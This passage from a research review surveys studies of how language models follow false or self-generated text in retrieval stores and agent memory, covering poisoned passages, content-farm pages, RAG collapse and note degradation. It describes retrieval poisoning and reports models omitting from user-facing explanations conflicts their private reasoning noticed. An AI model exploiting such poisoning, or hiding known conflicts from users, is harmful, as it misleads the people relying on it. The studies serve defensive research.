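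In a separate test with 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model either to answer only from the document or to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | False sentence alone | Reminded of its answer in the same message | Own answer earlier in the conversation | Told to use its own knowledge |
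|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

In four of the five models, a single sentence overrode the trained answer almost every time. Most of them followed the sentence less often if they had already given an answer, but mainly when that answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own words. A reminder in the same message barely affected GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's figure of 53.4% is low partly because about a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither answer.

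The instruction had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%, even though the same sentence was still in the context. Claude's trained answers were therefore still available to it while it was following the false sentence. Rates in the first column may be high partly because the models treated the sentence as a premise they were supposed to accept. This makes little difference for drift, since the output changes either way, but it means that whoever writes the instructions around a memory store has a lot of control over how much the store can change the model's output.

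How well known a fact was mattered mainly when the model's own answer was already in the conversation. In that case, Claude followed the false sentence for 95.3% of obscure subjects and 71.7% of popular ones. The corresponding rates were 94.6% and 71.0% for GPT-5.5, and 84.6% and 53.8% for Llama. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its results give that figure for obscure ones.) Gemini's rates hardly differed, at 96.0% and 94.5%. When the false sentence appeared without the model's own answer, popularity made almost no difference except for Llama, which followed the sentence for 94.7% of obscure subjects and 72.0% of popular ones.

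Llama's exception exposed a problem with the design. The program chose wrong answers at random from the right category, so some were impossible. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another named someone who died in 1954 as the director of *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008. A model could reject these without knowing the right answer. Most of the 60 sentences that Llama rejected concerned facts it had answered correctly on its own and were not impossible in this way. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions, the effect of popularity in the conversation test became weaker but remained statistically significant.

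With no document, the models answered between 39.6% (DeepSeek) and 62.0% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly, so in many cases the false sentence replaced one wrong answer with another. When reminded of its answer in the same message, Llama followed the false sentence for 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. For Claude and GPT-5.5, these two rates differed by about two percentage points or less.

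The study is also limited because most of its questions concern films and other creative works, and each document was a single invented sentence, much shorter than a typical stored record. It never varied how coherent the documents were, so its explanation for the gap between the two older studies depends on those studies' results.

### Conflicts with facts the models reliably know

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested models only on questions the models could already answer. They took 150 university-level questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that were suitable and that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and a Gemini model. For each question, another model wrote a document supporting the most tempting wrong answer. They also used two existing sets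 of conflicts, again keeping only questions that the models could answer unaided.

The models usually adopted the document's answer on every dataset except FaithEval, whose documents contradict widely accepted facts. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their trained answer most often. The documents misled the models most on psychology questions, where the models also mentioned the conflict least often. So a plausible false version can easily displace even facts that current models have learned well.

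Only about a third of responses mentioned that the document contradicted what the model had learned in training. For every model, these responses were much more likely than the others to keep the trained answer. The private reasoning of Gemini and the two open-weight models often mentioned the conflict when the explanation given to the user did not.

A model may adopt a false note from its memory system without mentioning that the note contradicts what it learned in training. If the system then stores the model's answer, the memory holds two entries that agree and no record of the contradiction.

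Luo and colleagues also embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 did the task more often, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than the other models.

Models do not always follow supplied text, however. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges that only had to check whether an answer matched an answer key. Some keys had a wrong entry in place of the correct one. With a random replacement on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because judges rejected answers that matched the altered key. With plausible replacements, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. Accuracy hardly changed when the altered key agreed with what the judge believed, so the judges could do the task and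 their trained knowledge was overriding the key.

The newest judge in the main results, GPT-5, lost less than three points in every test. The version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering also lost less than the standard version on the science questions, falling from 99.0% to 85.2% rather than from 98.6% to 49.3%. If this pattern holds more widely, newer models follow supplied text more faithfully, so they benefit more from a good store but are also harmed more by a bad one.

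### Does it matter who wrote the text?

In most of these experiments, a program or a model wrote the false text, and there was no human-written version for comparison. A store mixes the model's own text with text from outside, so if the model follows one kind more readily, those entries would have more influence than the others.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, tested this directly on models from 2023. For each question, a search program fetched the best-matching Wikipedia passage, about 100 words long, and a model wrote a background passage of similar length. The model answered once from each passage alone. Tan and colleagues kept a question only if each answer appeared in its passage and exactly one of the two answers was correct. They then gave the model both passages in random order and checked which answer it gave.

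The models overwhelmingly used the passage they had written. When only the generated passage was right, GPT-4 answered 91.3% of the search questions correctly. When only the Wikipedia passage was right, it answered 17.7% correctly, although it had answered all of those questions correctly when given the Wikipedia passage alone. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models also scored below 23% whenever only the Wikipedia passage was right.

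This preference is partly justified. Among GPT-4's conflicts on the search questions, the generated passage was right in 1,120 cases and the Wikipedia passage in 763, so always choosing the generated one would have given the right answer 59% of the time. But the reason for retrieving documents is to give the model information it doesn't already know, and a model that always chooses the generated passage can't learn that information from Wikipedia.

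Tan and colleagues tested whether the model prefers the generated passage because it repeats what the model learned in training. They kept only the questions where the model's answer with no documents differed from the answers in both passages, which could happen because writing a passage sometimes led the model to a different answer. The preference was just as strong on these questions. When the Wikipedia passage was right, GPT-3.5 still gave the generated passage's answer 67.8% of the time, the Wikipedia answer 12.9% of the time and its own earlier answer 0.9% of the time.

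Similarity to the question explained more of the models' preference for generated passages. On a set of trivia questions, the generated passages scored 0.37 for word overlap with the question, while the Wikipedia passages scored 0.18. The preference was stronger where this gap was larger. Text that repeats a question's wording tends to state the answer directly, while a Wikipedia passage may require the reader to recognise a synonym or draw an inference. The evidence is correlational, because Tan and colleagues could not get the models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it.

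The researchers tested whether completeness explains the preference for generated passages. Search systems cut articles into pieces of fixed length, so a retrieved passage can start or stop in the middle of a thought, whereas a model writes a passage with a beginning and an end. When the researchers let GPT-3.5 write longer passages and cut those to the same length, its preference for generated passages weakened. Of the answers that matched either passage, the share matching the generated one fell from 88% to 74% on the search questions. For Llama 2 13B, it fell from 80% to 63%. Whether the cut fell at the end of a sentence made little difference, so the preference depended on how fully the passage covered its subject. Answers still matched the cut passages more often than the retrieved ones, so completeness explains only part of the preference.

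The models also preferred passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own. Later work casts doubt on whether authorship itself matters. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines*, Ross, Koopman and colleagues (2026) rewrote or shortened the same retrieved documents, sometimes with a language model and sometimes without. When they compared versions that kept equal amounts of the information needed for the answer, it no longer mattered whether a model had written them. The amount of information kept also explained an apparent preference for text from the same family of models. They cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found accuracy mattered more than authorship on factual questions.

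*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines experiments in which models choose between texts. It finds that models share a preference for model-written text, but it detects no extra preference for their own. Neither of these newer studies repeats the 2024 test, in which two passages gave different answers, so the large effect in that test is established for GPT-4 and other models of that time but remains uncertain for current models.

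For memory, the features that explain the preference may matter more than who wrote the text. A distilled note is short, complete and often worded in the terms of the task, while a raw record is long and may reach the model in pieces. If current models still favour direct, complete text, they could follow a wrong note over the correct record it came from, although whether agents act on distilled notes at all is a separate question. A preference for model-written text could also compound over many rounds as a model cites its own documents, which is the subject of *RAG Collapse* (2026).

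### How much false text lowers accuracy

The experiments on single facts don't show how much false text damages a longer answer that combines many documents. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on four sets of requests for long factual answers, including biographies. The system retrieved 20 passages for each request. GPT-4o-mini had edited some of these passages, keeping them fluent and on topic but giving each at least one checkable error, such as a changed date, a reversed verdict or an invented committee. A program divided each answer into claims, checked them against evidence and calculated a score out of 100. The scores below are averages over the four sets.

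| Model | No passages | All accurate | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 | 54.4 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 70.6 | 41.7 | 25.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 | 82.2 | 45.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.8 | 72.1 | 46.6 | 30.9 |

Every model did much worse with half its passages altered than with no passages. GPT-4o-mini scored about 9 points higher with accurate passages than with none, and 22 points lower than with none when half were altered. If its score fell linearly between these two points, retrieval would stop helping once about 15% of the passages contained errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, which gained only two points from accurate passages, the same calculation gives less than 4%. These are rough estimates because Eletter and colleagues did not test shares that low, but they suggest that a store can do net harm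 while most of its entries are still correct.

When all the passages were altered, GPT-4o-mini scored between 24 and 46 points lower on the four sets than it had without passages. Its lowest score was on biographies, where it fell from 59.0 to 22.7. However, these errors were designed to mislead while looking harmless. Ordinary mistakes in stored text could be less damaging, since many would concern details that no later task needs.

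Eletter and colleagues also built a defence that compares sentences from different passages, removes those that contradict the rest, and checks whether the remaining sentences agree and come from several websites. If they don't, the system discards all the passages and prompts the model to answer from its own knowledge. The defence raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 83.4 with half the passages altered and to 78.0 with all of them altered.

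The defence depends on errors differing from one another, and Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that false claims repeated across sources could pass as true. That would be a serious weakness in a memory store, because a model could draw one wrong lesson and restate it in ten notes, which would then all match. A memory system that uses this kind of check would have to count all of the model's own notes as a single source.

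### Which facts a store can override

A model is most likely to follow stored text instead of its training when the text concerns facts it barely learned. In the conversation test with GPT-5.5, a false sentence overrode the trained answer for nearly all obscure subjects but only about seven in ten popular ones. By extension, the model should follow stored text even more readily on matters that training never covered, such as the deadlines of a user's project, because it has no trained answer.

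Whether a fact changes over time may also affect which source a model follows. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) reports that supplied text changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly. Whether a fact changes predicted resistance to supplied text better than the fact's popularity did. This is inconvenient because a store is most useful for keeping changing facts up to date.

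Jeripity Venkata found no such effect. The number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, did not predict whether models followed the false sentence. But that count includes every edit to the entry, so it is a poor measure of how often the tested facts change. The director of an old film, for example, stays the same however often the film's entry is edited.

Whether a correction works also depends on what else is in the store. Xie and colleagues gave models passages for and against their trained answer together. The supporting passages included the model's own explanation of why its answer was right. With one passage on each side, GPT-4 kept its trained answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it saw only contradicting passages. With two on each side, the figure rose to 75.4%. Even when two passages contradicted its answer and one supported it, GPT-4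 kept it about half the time. A model may therefore follow a correction that it retrieves alone, but ignore it when it also retrieves its earlier answers.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) finds that repeating a claim in several paraphrases can also override trained knowledge, and can influence a model more than varied evidence does. It also finds that early evidence in the input sets an answer that later evidence does not change. The effect of order differs between models. In tests by Xie and colleagues, Llama 2 7B kept its trained answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8% when the contradicting passage did, while GPT-4's rate changed by less than two percentage points. Changing how a system sorts its search results could therefore change a model's answers even if the stored text stays the same.

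Even retrieved text that doesn't contradict a model can stop it from giving the answer it learned in training. When Xie and colleagues showed ChatGPT a single irrelevant passage, it gave its trained answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time, although it had answered the same questions without any passage. A store that returns unrelated notes could make a model of that generation appear to lack facts that are still in its weights.

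These experiments create a conflict in every test case, but Augenstein reports that such conflicts are rare in documents from real searches. They may be rarer still in a store that the model wrote itself, since its notes come from the same weights as its answers. Notes that do contradict training will mostly come from outside information, such as a test result or a user's correction, or from a mistake the model made while writing. When such a note is plausible and is the only relevant one, current models will usually follow it, whether it is a correction or a mistake.

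## What happens when a retrieval store fills with the model's own documents?

Current models usually follow a retrieved sentence that contradicts their trained answer, and the model itself may have written that sentence. If a system saves its answers, or if users publish them as web pages that a search tool later finds, the model can use its earlier answers as evidence for new ones. Several research groups have simulated this loop by asking the same questions repeatedly while the store fills up. The answers grew more alike, and accuracy hardly changed in the studies that measured it.

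### Asking the same question for up to thirty rounds

In *RAG Collapse* (August 2026), Gregory Druck and Ethan Smith used 1,019 questions that have no single right answer. Most were entity questions, which ask for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. The rest were editorial questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. For each question, they collected the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in January 2026. Every simulation then repeated the same cycle:

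1. The model reads the pages and answers the question ten times.
2. The model expands one or more of these answers into online articles, with an instruction not to change the answer.
3. The articles replace some or all of the pages, or join them in a pool, and the next round begins.

The "Replace All" simulation swapped every page for a new article in each round and ran for 10 rounds. "Replace One" swapped one page per round for 20 rounds, so no original page was left after the tenth. "Search" deleted nothing and added one article per round to the original pages for up to 30 rounds. A search program chose the ten most relevant excerpts for the model to read. "Search" is the closest of the three to a real memory system, because new and old text compete for a place in the model's input.

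An entity question counted as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named exactly the same things. For an editorial question, GPT-5.2 compared ten pairs of answers, and the question counted as collapsed if it judged all ten pairs to be paraphrases. By these definitions, 1,216 of the 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. The table gives the percentage of questions that had collapsed in the first round, before the model had read any of its own articles, and in the last round.

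| Simulation and model | Entity questions, first round | Entity questions, last round | Editorial questions, first round | Editorial questions, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3 | 88 | 30 | 91 |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3 | 88 | 21 | 95 |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 80 | 7 | 69 |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 92 | 11 | 98 |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2 | 77 | 32 | 75 |
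| Search, GPT-5.2 | 7 | 74 | 8 | 83 |

Across all simulations, about 8% met the definition in the first round, so the loop raised the rate roughly tenfold. In control runs without articles written by the model, answers varied only as much as would be expected from random sampling.

One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a live-video site. At first, GPT-5.2 named Kai Cenat in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared in all the answers or none. xQc was now in all of them, and Ninja, whom the model had often named at first, was in none. When Druck and Smith ran this question nine times, a different set of streamers remained each time.

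Part of this is chance. In Replace One, only one of the ten answers in each round becomes an article, so a streamer named in two of them has an 80% chance of being left out of that article. The model also exaggerates the majority view in what it reads. An entity generally appeared in more of the ten answers than of the ten pages, and its share of answers levelled off once about five pages mentioned it. Entities with an early lead therefore tend to extend it, as they do in an append store whose model always gives the most likely answer. Even entities named in every first-round answer had dropped out by the end in 7–10% of cases.

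### Why one article has so much influence

Replacing one original page with an article by the model had most of the immediate effect of replacing all of them. In the second round of Replace One, when the model read one of its own articles alongside the remaining original pages, 22.8% of the entity questions had collapsed, up from 3%. In the second round of Replace All, when it read only its own articles, the figure was 28.7%.

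The model also cited that article far more often than the other pages. The citation rate was 38.9% for the article, 7.4% for original pages written by people, and 9.4% for original pages that a detection program classified as AI-generated. About 40% of the original pages were classified as AI-generated, yet hardly any entity questions had collapsed at the start, so AI-generated text in general was not enough to cause the collapse.

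The model cited its own articles more often than original pages of similar measured quality. To test whether quality explained the preference, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The self-authored articles scored higher on most of them, particularly on how directly they answered the question, but no higher on accuracy. Among the 193 pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the original pages 13.3% of the time. In a regression that accounted for all eight scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to a page's citation rate.

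These controls don't establish that the model prefers text because it wrote it. The model wrote the article to answer this exact question, using the same pages the article later competed with. The article therefore states the conclusion the model was likely to draw from those pages anyway, and any summary with the same conclusion might attract as many citations. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't separate the article's content from its style. They did not test articles written by a different model or articles with a different answer.

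Older evidence suggests that a passage's content matters more than who wrote it. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase human-written passages without changing the facts. Both models rated their own versions higher when asked to score the passages' quality on a five-point scale. When asked how suitable each passage was for answering a question, GPT-3.5 no longer showed a significant preference for its own versions, but Llama 2 still favoured its own by 0.56 points on one set of questions and 0.23 on another. GPT-3.5 also preferred a human-written passage with the right answer to its own passage with a wrong one.

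Why a model favours its own articles matters for the design of a memory system. If the cause is style, having a second model rewrite the notes should weaken the loop. If the cause is that the articles' conclusions match the model's, rewriting them would change little, and only notes with different conclusions would help.

### Which simulations did not collapse

Of the 1,528 simulations, 312 did not end in collapse. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest collapse rate, at 69% on editorial questions, and its answers more often included entities that only a few pages mentioned. In the Search simulations, entity questions were less likely to end in collapse when the first answers were longer or named more entities, though the correlations were modest (−0.25 for length and −0.34 for the number of entities).

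While designing the study, Druck and Smith also found that collapse was slower when the search program cut pages into smaller pieces. They take this as a sign that an article is influential because it gives a complete answer in one place. Collapse was faster when answers were short, and when the researchers stored raw answers instead of expanding them into articles. They avoided both conditions in the final experiments to keep the comparison with web pages fair. An agent's memory usually contains short notes or raw answers, so it could collapse faster than these simulations.

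The simulations also made collapse more likely by adding no new human-written pages after the first round to counter the loop. Druck and Smith left such pages out because they would have had to guess how many would appear and what they would contain. They also did not test prompts designed to preserve variety.

### Less varied or less accurate?

*RAG Collapse* measures only a loss of variety. Druck and Smith excluded factual questions because answers to a question with one correct answer should agree from the start. They didn't score the answers for accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a narrower list of the best video games is better or worse than the earlier lists.

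The study also lacks a no-memory baseline, in which the models answer the same questions without any pages, so it can't show whether the collapsed answers moved toward or away from what the models learned in training. The nine Twitch runs suggest that training alone doesn't determine the result, since the same model ended with a different list each time.

The authors have a commercial interest in the subject. They work at Graphite, a marketing company that, among other things, tracks how AI systems answer questions about brands and products. According to the biographies in *AI Search Collapse*, Graphite's own version of the paper, Druck is the company's chief AI officer, and Smith, its founder and chief executive, teaches search engine optimisation and its equivalent for AI answers. The finding that one article can change what a model recommends makes services like Graphite's look more valuable.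 The authors have published their raw data, so others can check the collapse rates.

### When generated text takes over the search results

An earlier simulation, *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), did measure accuracy. It used 200 questions from each of four factual question sets and ran ten rounds with five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B. In the first round, each model answered every question from its own knowledge, writing one document per question, and these documents were added to a store of human-written text. In each later round, a search program fetched five documents per question from the store, the models wrote new answers from them, and those answers were added to the store.

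The generated documents quickly rose to the top of the search results. After the first round, the store held only five of them per question. On one set of questions, they filled 81% of the top five places when the program BGE ranked documents by meaning, and 34% when BM25, an older program, matched keywords. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results for every set of questions. The number of generated documents could by itself explain much of this, because the store then held 50 per question, enough to fill all 50 places.

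Between the first round and the last, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five retrieved documents also fell, by an average of 21.4% on one set of questions and 19.4% on another. The models still answered about as many questions correctly as before.

The two results fit together because the model's answer to each question became fixed as either right or wrong. In the early rounds, a model could answer correctly even if only one or two of its five documents contained the right answer, and could answer wrongly even if one of them did. By the tenth round, the documents for correctly answered questions almost always contained the right answer, and the documents for wrongly answered questions almost never did. Fewer than 1% of the questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next.

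Suppose, hypothetically, that a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its documents contain the right answer for those 60 and for 20 of the others. After ten rounds, the system still answers the same 60 correctly, but for 15 of the other 20, documents repeating the wrong answer have replaced those with the right one. The documents now contain the right answer for 65 questions instead of 80, although the system's accuracy is still 60%. A better model, or a person who checks the sources, could have corrected 20 of the wrong answers before the ten rounds but only five after them.

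*Spiral of Silence* also includes a version of the experiment with a series of increasingly capable models. Accuracy rose, from 29.5% to 33.7% on one set of questions, while the human-written share of the top five results fell from 78% to 6%. Measuring accuracy alone would have shown only the improvement. In another version, the researchers filled the store with documents supporting false answers. Accuracy fell sharply at first, but the number of correct answers then grew over later rounds, perhaps because the models drew on their trained knowledge and the remaining human-written text. A loop can therefore correct some errors introduced from outside if the model learned the right answers in training.

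### Do search programs prefer generated text?

The advantage of generated text in search results depends partly on how the search program was trained. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 programs on 14 collections that paired human-written passages with AI rewrites. The five programs trained on passages that people had labelled as relevant to a query all ranked the rewrites higher on every collection, although nine of these 70 differences were not statistically significant. Results for the other eight were mixed.

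To check that the training was responsible, Huang and colleagues took three programs that had learned without such labels and trained them on labelled examples. All three shifted toward the generated text. On one collection, one program's preference for human-written passages fell from 0.280 to 0.012, on a scale where 1 means only human-written text reaches the top five.

One proposed explanation is that a retrieval program learns from labelled passages to use fluency as a shortcut for judging relevance. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and predictable than the rest, and so does text written by models. A program that favours fluency will therefore also favour generated text. But a passage's predictability correlated only very weakly with its ranking (−0.02 to −0.03), so predictability alone explains little of the preference for generated text.

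Answers can converge even without a biased search program. In *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), three small models from different companies shared a store that began with 20 human-written posts about cryptocurrency. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the store, wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin and added it to the store. The original posts stayed in the store, but by the end they made up only about 10% of it. The distance between the models' average answers fell from over 20 to around 5, and the final answers were nearly identical in meaning.

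This experiment covered only one question, and its design may have helped the answers converge, because the models read ten posts at the first step and about a hundred at the last, and larger random samples from the same store resemble one another more. Even so, the experiment shows that keeping the original text in a store does not guarantee that answers stay varied.

### How stable accuracy can hide a change of sources

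In a newer simulation, accuracy also stayed stable while the sources changed. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with 1,000 search questions and ten web pages for each. GPT-5-nano then wrote 20 new pages per question in the style of a content farm, a site that mass-produces articles to attract search traffic. Each combined a random selection of the original pages. Yu and colleagues added one generated page per question in each of 20 rounds, until generated pages made up 67% of the pool.

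By then, generated pages made up 81% of the top ten results and 87% of the pages the model cited in its answers when BM25 did the ranking. When a language model did the ranking, the figures were 80% and 82%. Answer accuracy changed little, falling from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and rising from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model.

Accuracy held up because about 67% of the generated pages agreed with the known answer, compared with 52% of the original pages. Pages that merge several sources can leave out mistakes that appear in only one source. But ten such pages provide less independent evidence than ten separately written ones, because they may all be based on the same original.

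In a second test, Yu and colleagues had a model write misleading pages without using the originals. By the last round, these pages made up 19% of BM25's top results, while the language-model ranker excluded nearly all of them. The answering model almost never cited them, but accuracy with BM25 still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The system didn't reread its own answers in either test, so these experiments on a polluted store don't show how errors would build up if each answer became the source for the next.

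All these accuracy figures come from questions with settled answers. A store full of agreeing documents is riskier when the facts change or the topic is new. If a company replaces its chief executive, one new page with the right name has to compete with dozens of generated pages that repeat the old one.

*Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how answers about a new topic circulate between the web, a search engine and a language model, none of which has any information on the topic at the start. The results suggest that if people adopt AI tools quickly and rely on them heavily, wrong answers can spread faster than people can check them. Data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange support one part of this argument. Good answers there took considerable time and effort to appear, so a wrong answer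 could be copied many times before anyone writes the right one.

### Does checking answers before storing them make the loop safe?

A system doesn't have to store everything its model writes. Chinthala (2025), in *Bidirectional RAG*, proposed testing each answer first and adding it to the store only if it passes three checks:

- **Entailment:** for each sentence, a separate program estimates the probability that one of the retrieved documents implies it. The average over all sentences must be at least 0.65.
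- **Attribution:** the documents that the answer cites must be among those the system retrieved.
- **Novelty:** the answer's embedding must differ enough from every document already in the store, with a similarity of at most 0.90.

Chinthala compared this system with a standard one that stores nothing and an unchecked one that stores every answer. All three used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on four sets of 500 questions. The table shows averages over three runs on each set.

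| System | Coverage (%) | Documents added | Citation score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.33 | 0 | 58.26 |
| Checked | 40.58 | 140 | 33.03 |
| Unchecked | 70.50 | 500 | 16.75 |

The checked system had twice the coverage of the standard one and added 72% fewer documents than the unchecked one. Chinthala concludes that a store can safely grow from a model's own answers if the checks are strict enough.

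Coverage is the share of questions for which the search finds a document whose embedding lies within a fixed distance of the question's. It doesn't measure whether the document is true. A stored answer usually repeats the wording of its question, so it is likely to be close to similar questions whether it is right or wrong. The unchecked system had the highest coverage of the three, so storing everything scores best on this measure. The standard system's coverage was zero on three of the four question sets, so almost any relevant text would have raised it.

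Chinthala does not report how many answers were correct. The only measure of answer quality is the citation score, which combines the share of an answer's citations that are correct with the share of all correct citations that the answer includes. This score fell from 58% to 33% when the system began storing checked answers. Only 400 of the 500 questions were meant for building the store, yet the unchecked system added 500 documents. If it also stored its answers to the 100 test questions, its reported coverage may be too high.

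The checks have gaps that would matter more over time. The entailment check compares an answer only with the retrieved documents, so once those include the model's own earlier answers, a new answer that repeats a stored mistake can pass. One invented sentence can also get through because the check uses an average. If nine sentences score 0.72 and the tenth scores 0.02, the average is exactly 0.65 and the answer passes.

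The novelty check should slow the build-up of near-identical documents, which would help against the kind of collapse described in *RAG Collapse*. But it could also reject a useful correction. A note that corrects only a date, for example, may be too similar to the wrong note to pass. In the *RAG Collapse* simulations, the first article the model wrote was enough to make many answers converge. That article would probably have passed all three checks, since the model based it on the retrieved pages and no similar article existed yet.

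The runs were also too short to show drift. The system received each question once and added about 140 documents, so only a few answers could have gone through several rounds of storage and reuse. The simulations in which answers converged repeated the same questions for 10 to 60 rounds. Chinthala lists long-term drift as unexplored.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WRITEBACK-RAG*, provide better evidence that stored model-written text can help, because they measured performance on the tasks themselves. Their system answers training questions with known answers, both with and without retrieved documents. It continues only if the documents improved the answer and the improved answer scored above a minimum. It then tests each document separately and keeps those that help. The model merges these into one short encyclopedia-style note without seeing the known answer. On one dataset, the system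 produced notes for 12,295 of 79,168 training questions.

Lu and colleagues tested the notes on new questions with two models, four retrieval methods and six datasets. Scores rose in all 48 combinations, by an average of 2.14 points. The gains were largest on a fact-checking dataset, at up to 5.8 points, and smallest on tasks such as looking up a single property of a person or place, where most were below one point.

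The known answers supply information from outside the loop. But the system checks only the source documents, not the finished note, so a mistake the model makes while merging them would still enter the store. The model also writes the notes once, directly from human-written Wikipedia text and never from earlier notes. Lu and colleagues keep the notes in a separate index, so an operator can delete them all without touching the original documents. The experiment therefore supports a single round of selective rewriting, but doesn't show what would happen if the system wrote new notes from its old ones.

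## Does an agent work better or worse as its notes accumulate?

An agent that keeps notes on its own work may rewrite them many times. It may add a lesson after every task, and many systems also merge and reword old lessons. Developers build agents this way because notes help, at least at first.

### The case for notes

In *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), an agent turns its past tasks into reusable routines and reads them before new tasks. On WebArena, which tests agents on simulated websites, its success rate was 12 percentage points higher than a standard agent's. This was a relative gain of 51%, which implies success rates of about 35.5% and 23.5%. The agent also took about two fewer steps per task, and did slightly better than a system that relied on routines written by people.

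*ReasoningBank* (2025) draws strategies from both failed and successful attempts, and reports consistent gains with less repeated exploration. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) presents ACE, a method that favours long, detailed notes. The paper warns that systems which optimise prompts tend to shorten them into generic advice, which hurts agents whose tasks depend on details.

These results show that an agent with notes can beat one with an empty store. They don't show whether the agent would do just as well by rereading the raw records behind the notes, or whether the gain lasts through hundreds of updates. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both questions.

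### A rise, then a fall

Zhang and colleagues ran most of their experiments in four existing test environments. In ALFWorld, an agent does household chores in a text-based simulation. In ScienceWorld, it carries out simple experiments, such as boiling a liquid, and in WebShop, it buys a product that matches a description. In AppWorld, it writes code to operate simulated apps. They also built a stream of puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out from examples how one grid of coloured cells turns into another.

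They compared two schedules for writing notes. In the one-pass schedule, the model reads the whole pool of records and writes its notes once. In the streaming one, it receives the records in batches and updates its notes after each batch, as an agent in use would. At test time the model reads all its notes, so a bad result can't be due to a failure to find the right note.

On ScienceWorld, streamed notes improved the agent's score for about 20 updates. The score then declined until the experiment ended at 100 updates, in some cases falling below the no-memory baseline. On WebShop, notes written with the method from *Agent Workflow Memory* gave a success rate of 0.64 when they came from 8 examples, but only 0.20, the same as without memory, when they came from 128. On ALFWorld, the agent scored 17 to 38 points lower with streaming than with the one-pass schedule.

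Notes that started out good also got worse with repeated rewriting. GPT-5.4 wrote ten notes from 768 successful ALFWorld records, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then rewrote them for 200 rounds, reading six more records each time. Qwen3.5 27B completed 41 of 48 test chores with the original notes, 22 with the final ones, and 19 with no notes. Two smaller Qwen models each completed 35 with the notes from round 20, but only 16 and 15 with the final ones, and each completed 15 with no notes. Because a weak model did the rewriting, this run is better evidence of what careless editing can do than of how a leading model would edit.

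By the last round, 21 of the 38 notes opened with nearly the same advice, to light the target with a desk lamp, though only 8 of the 48 test chores involved a lamp. Two other notes were identical to each other. The store had also lost a useful tip from the earlier notes, that an agent can cool an object with the fridge without first putting it inside.

### Failing puzzles it could already solve

The most striking test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model went through them one at a time, saw the correct solution to each and updated its notes. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%), although its notes came from correct solutions to those very puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all 19 at once, it still solved at least 18. (The paper's abstract says that GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of the puzzles, but according to the results it solved about that share.)

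In ten repeats of the experiment, the gap between the schedules averaged about 14 points, compared with at least 42 in the first run. Streaming averaged 55.8%, close to the original figure, but the one-pass schedule averaged 70.0% instead of nearly 100%.

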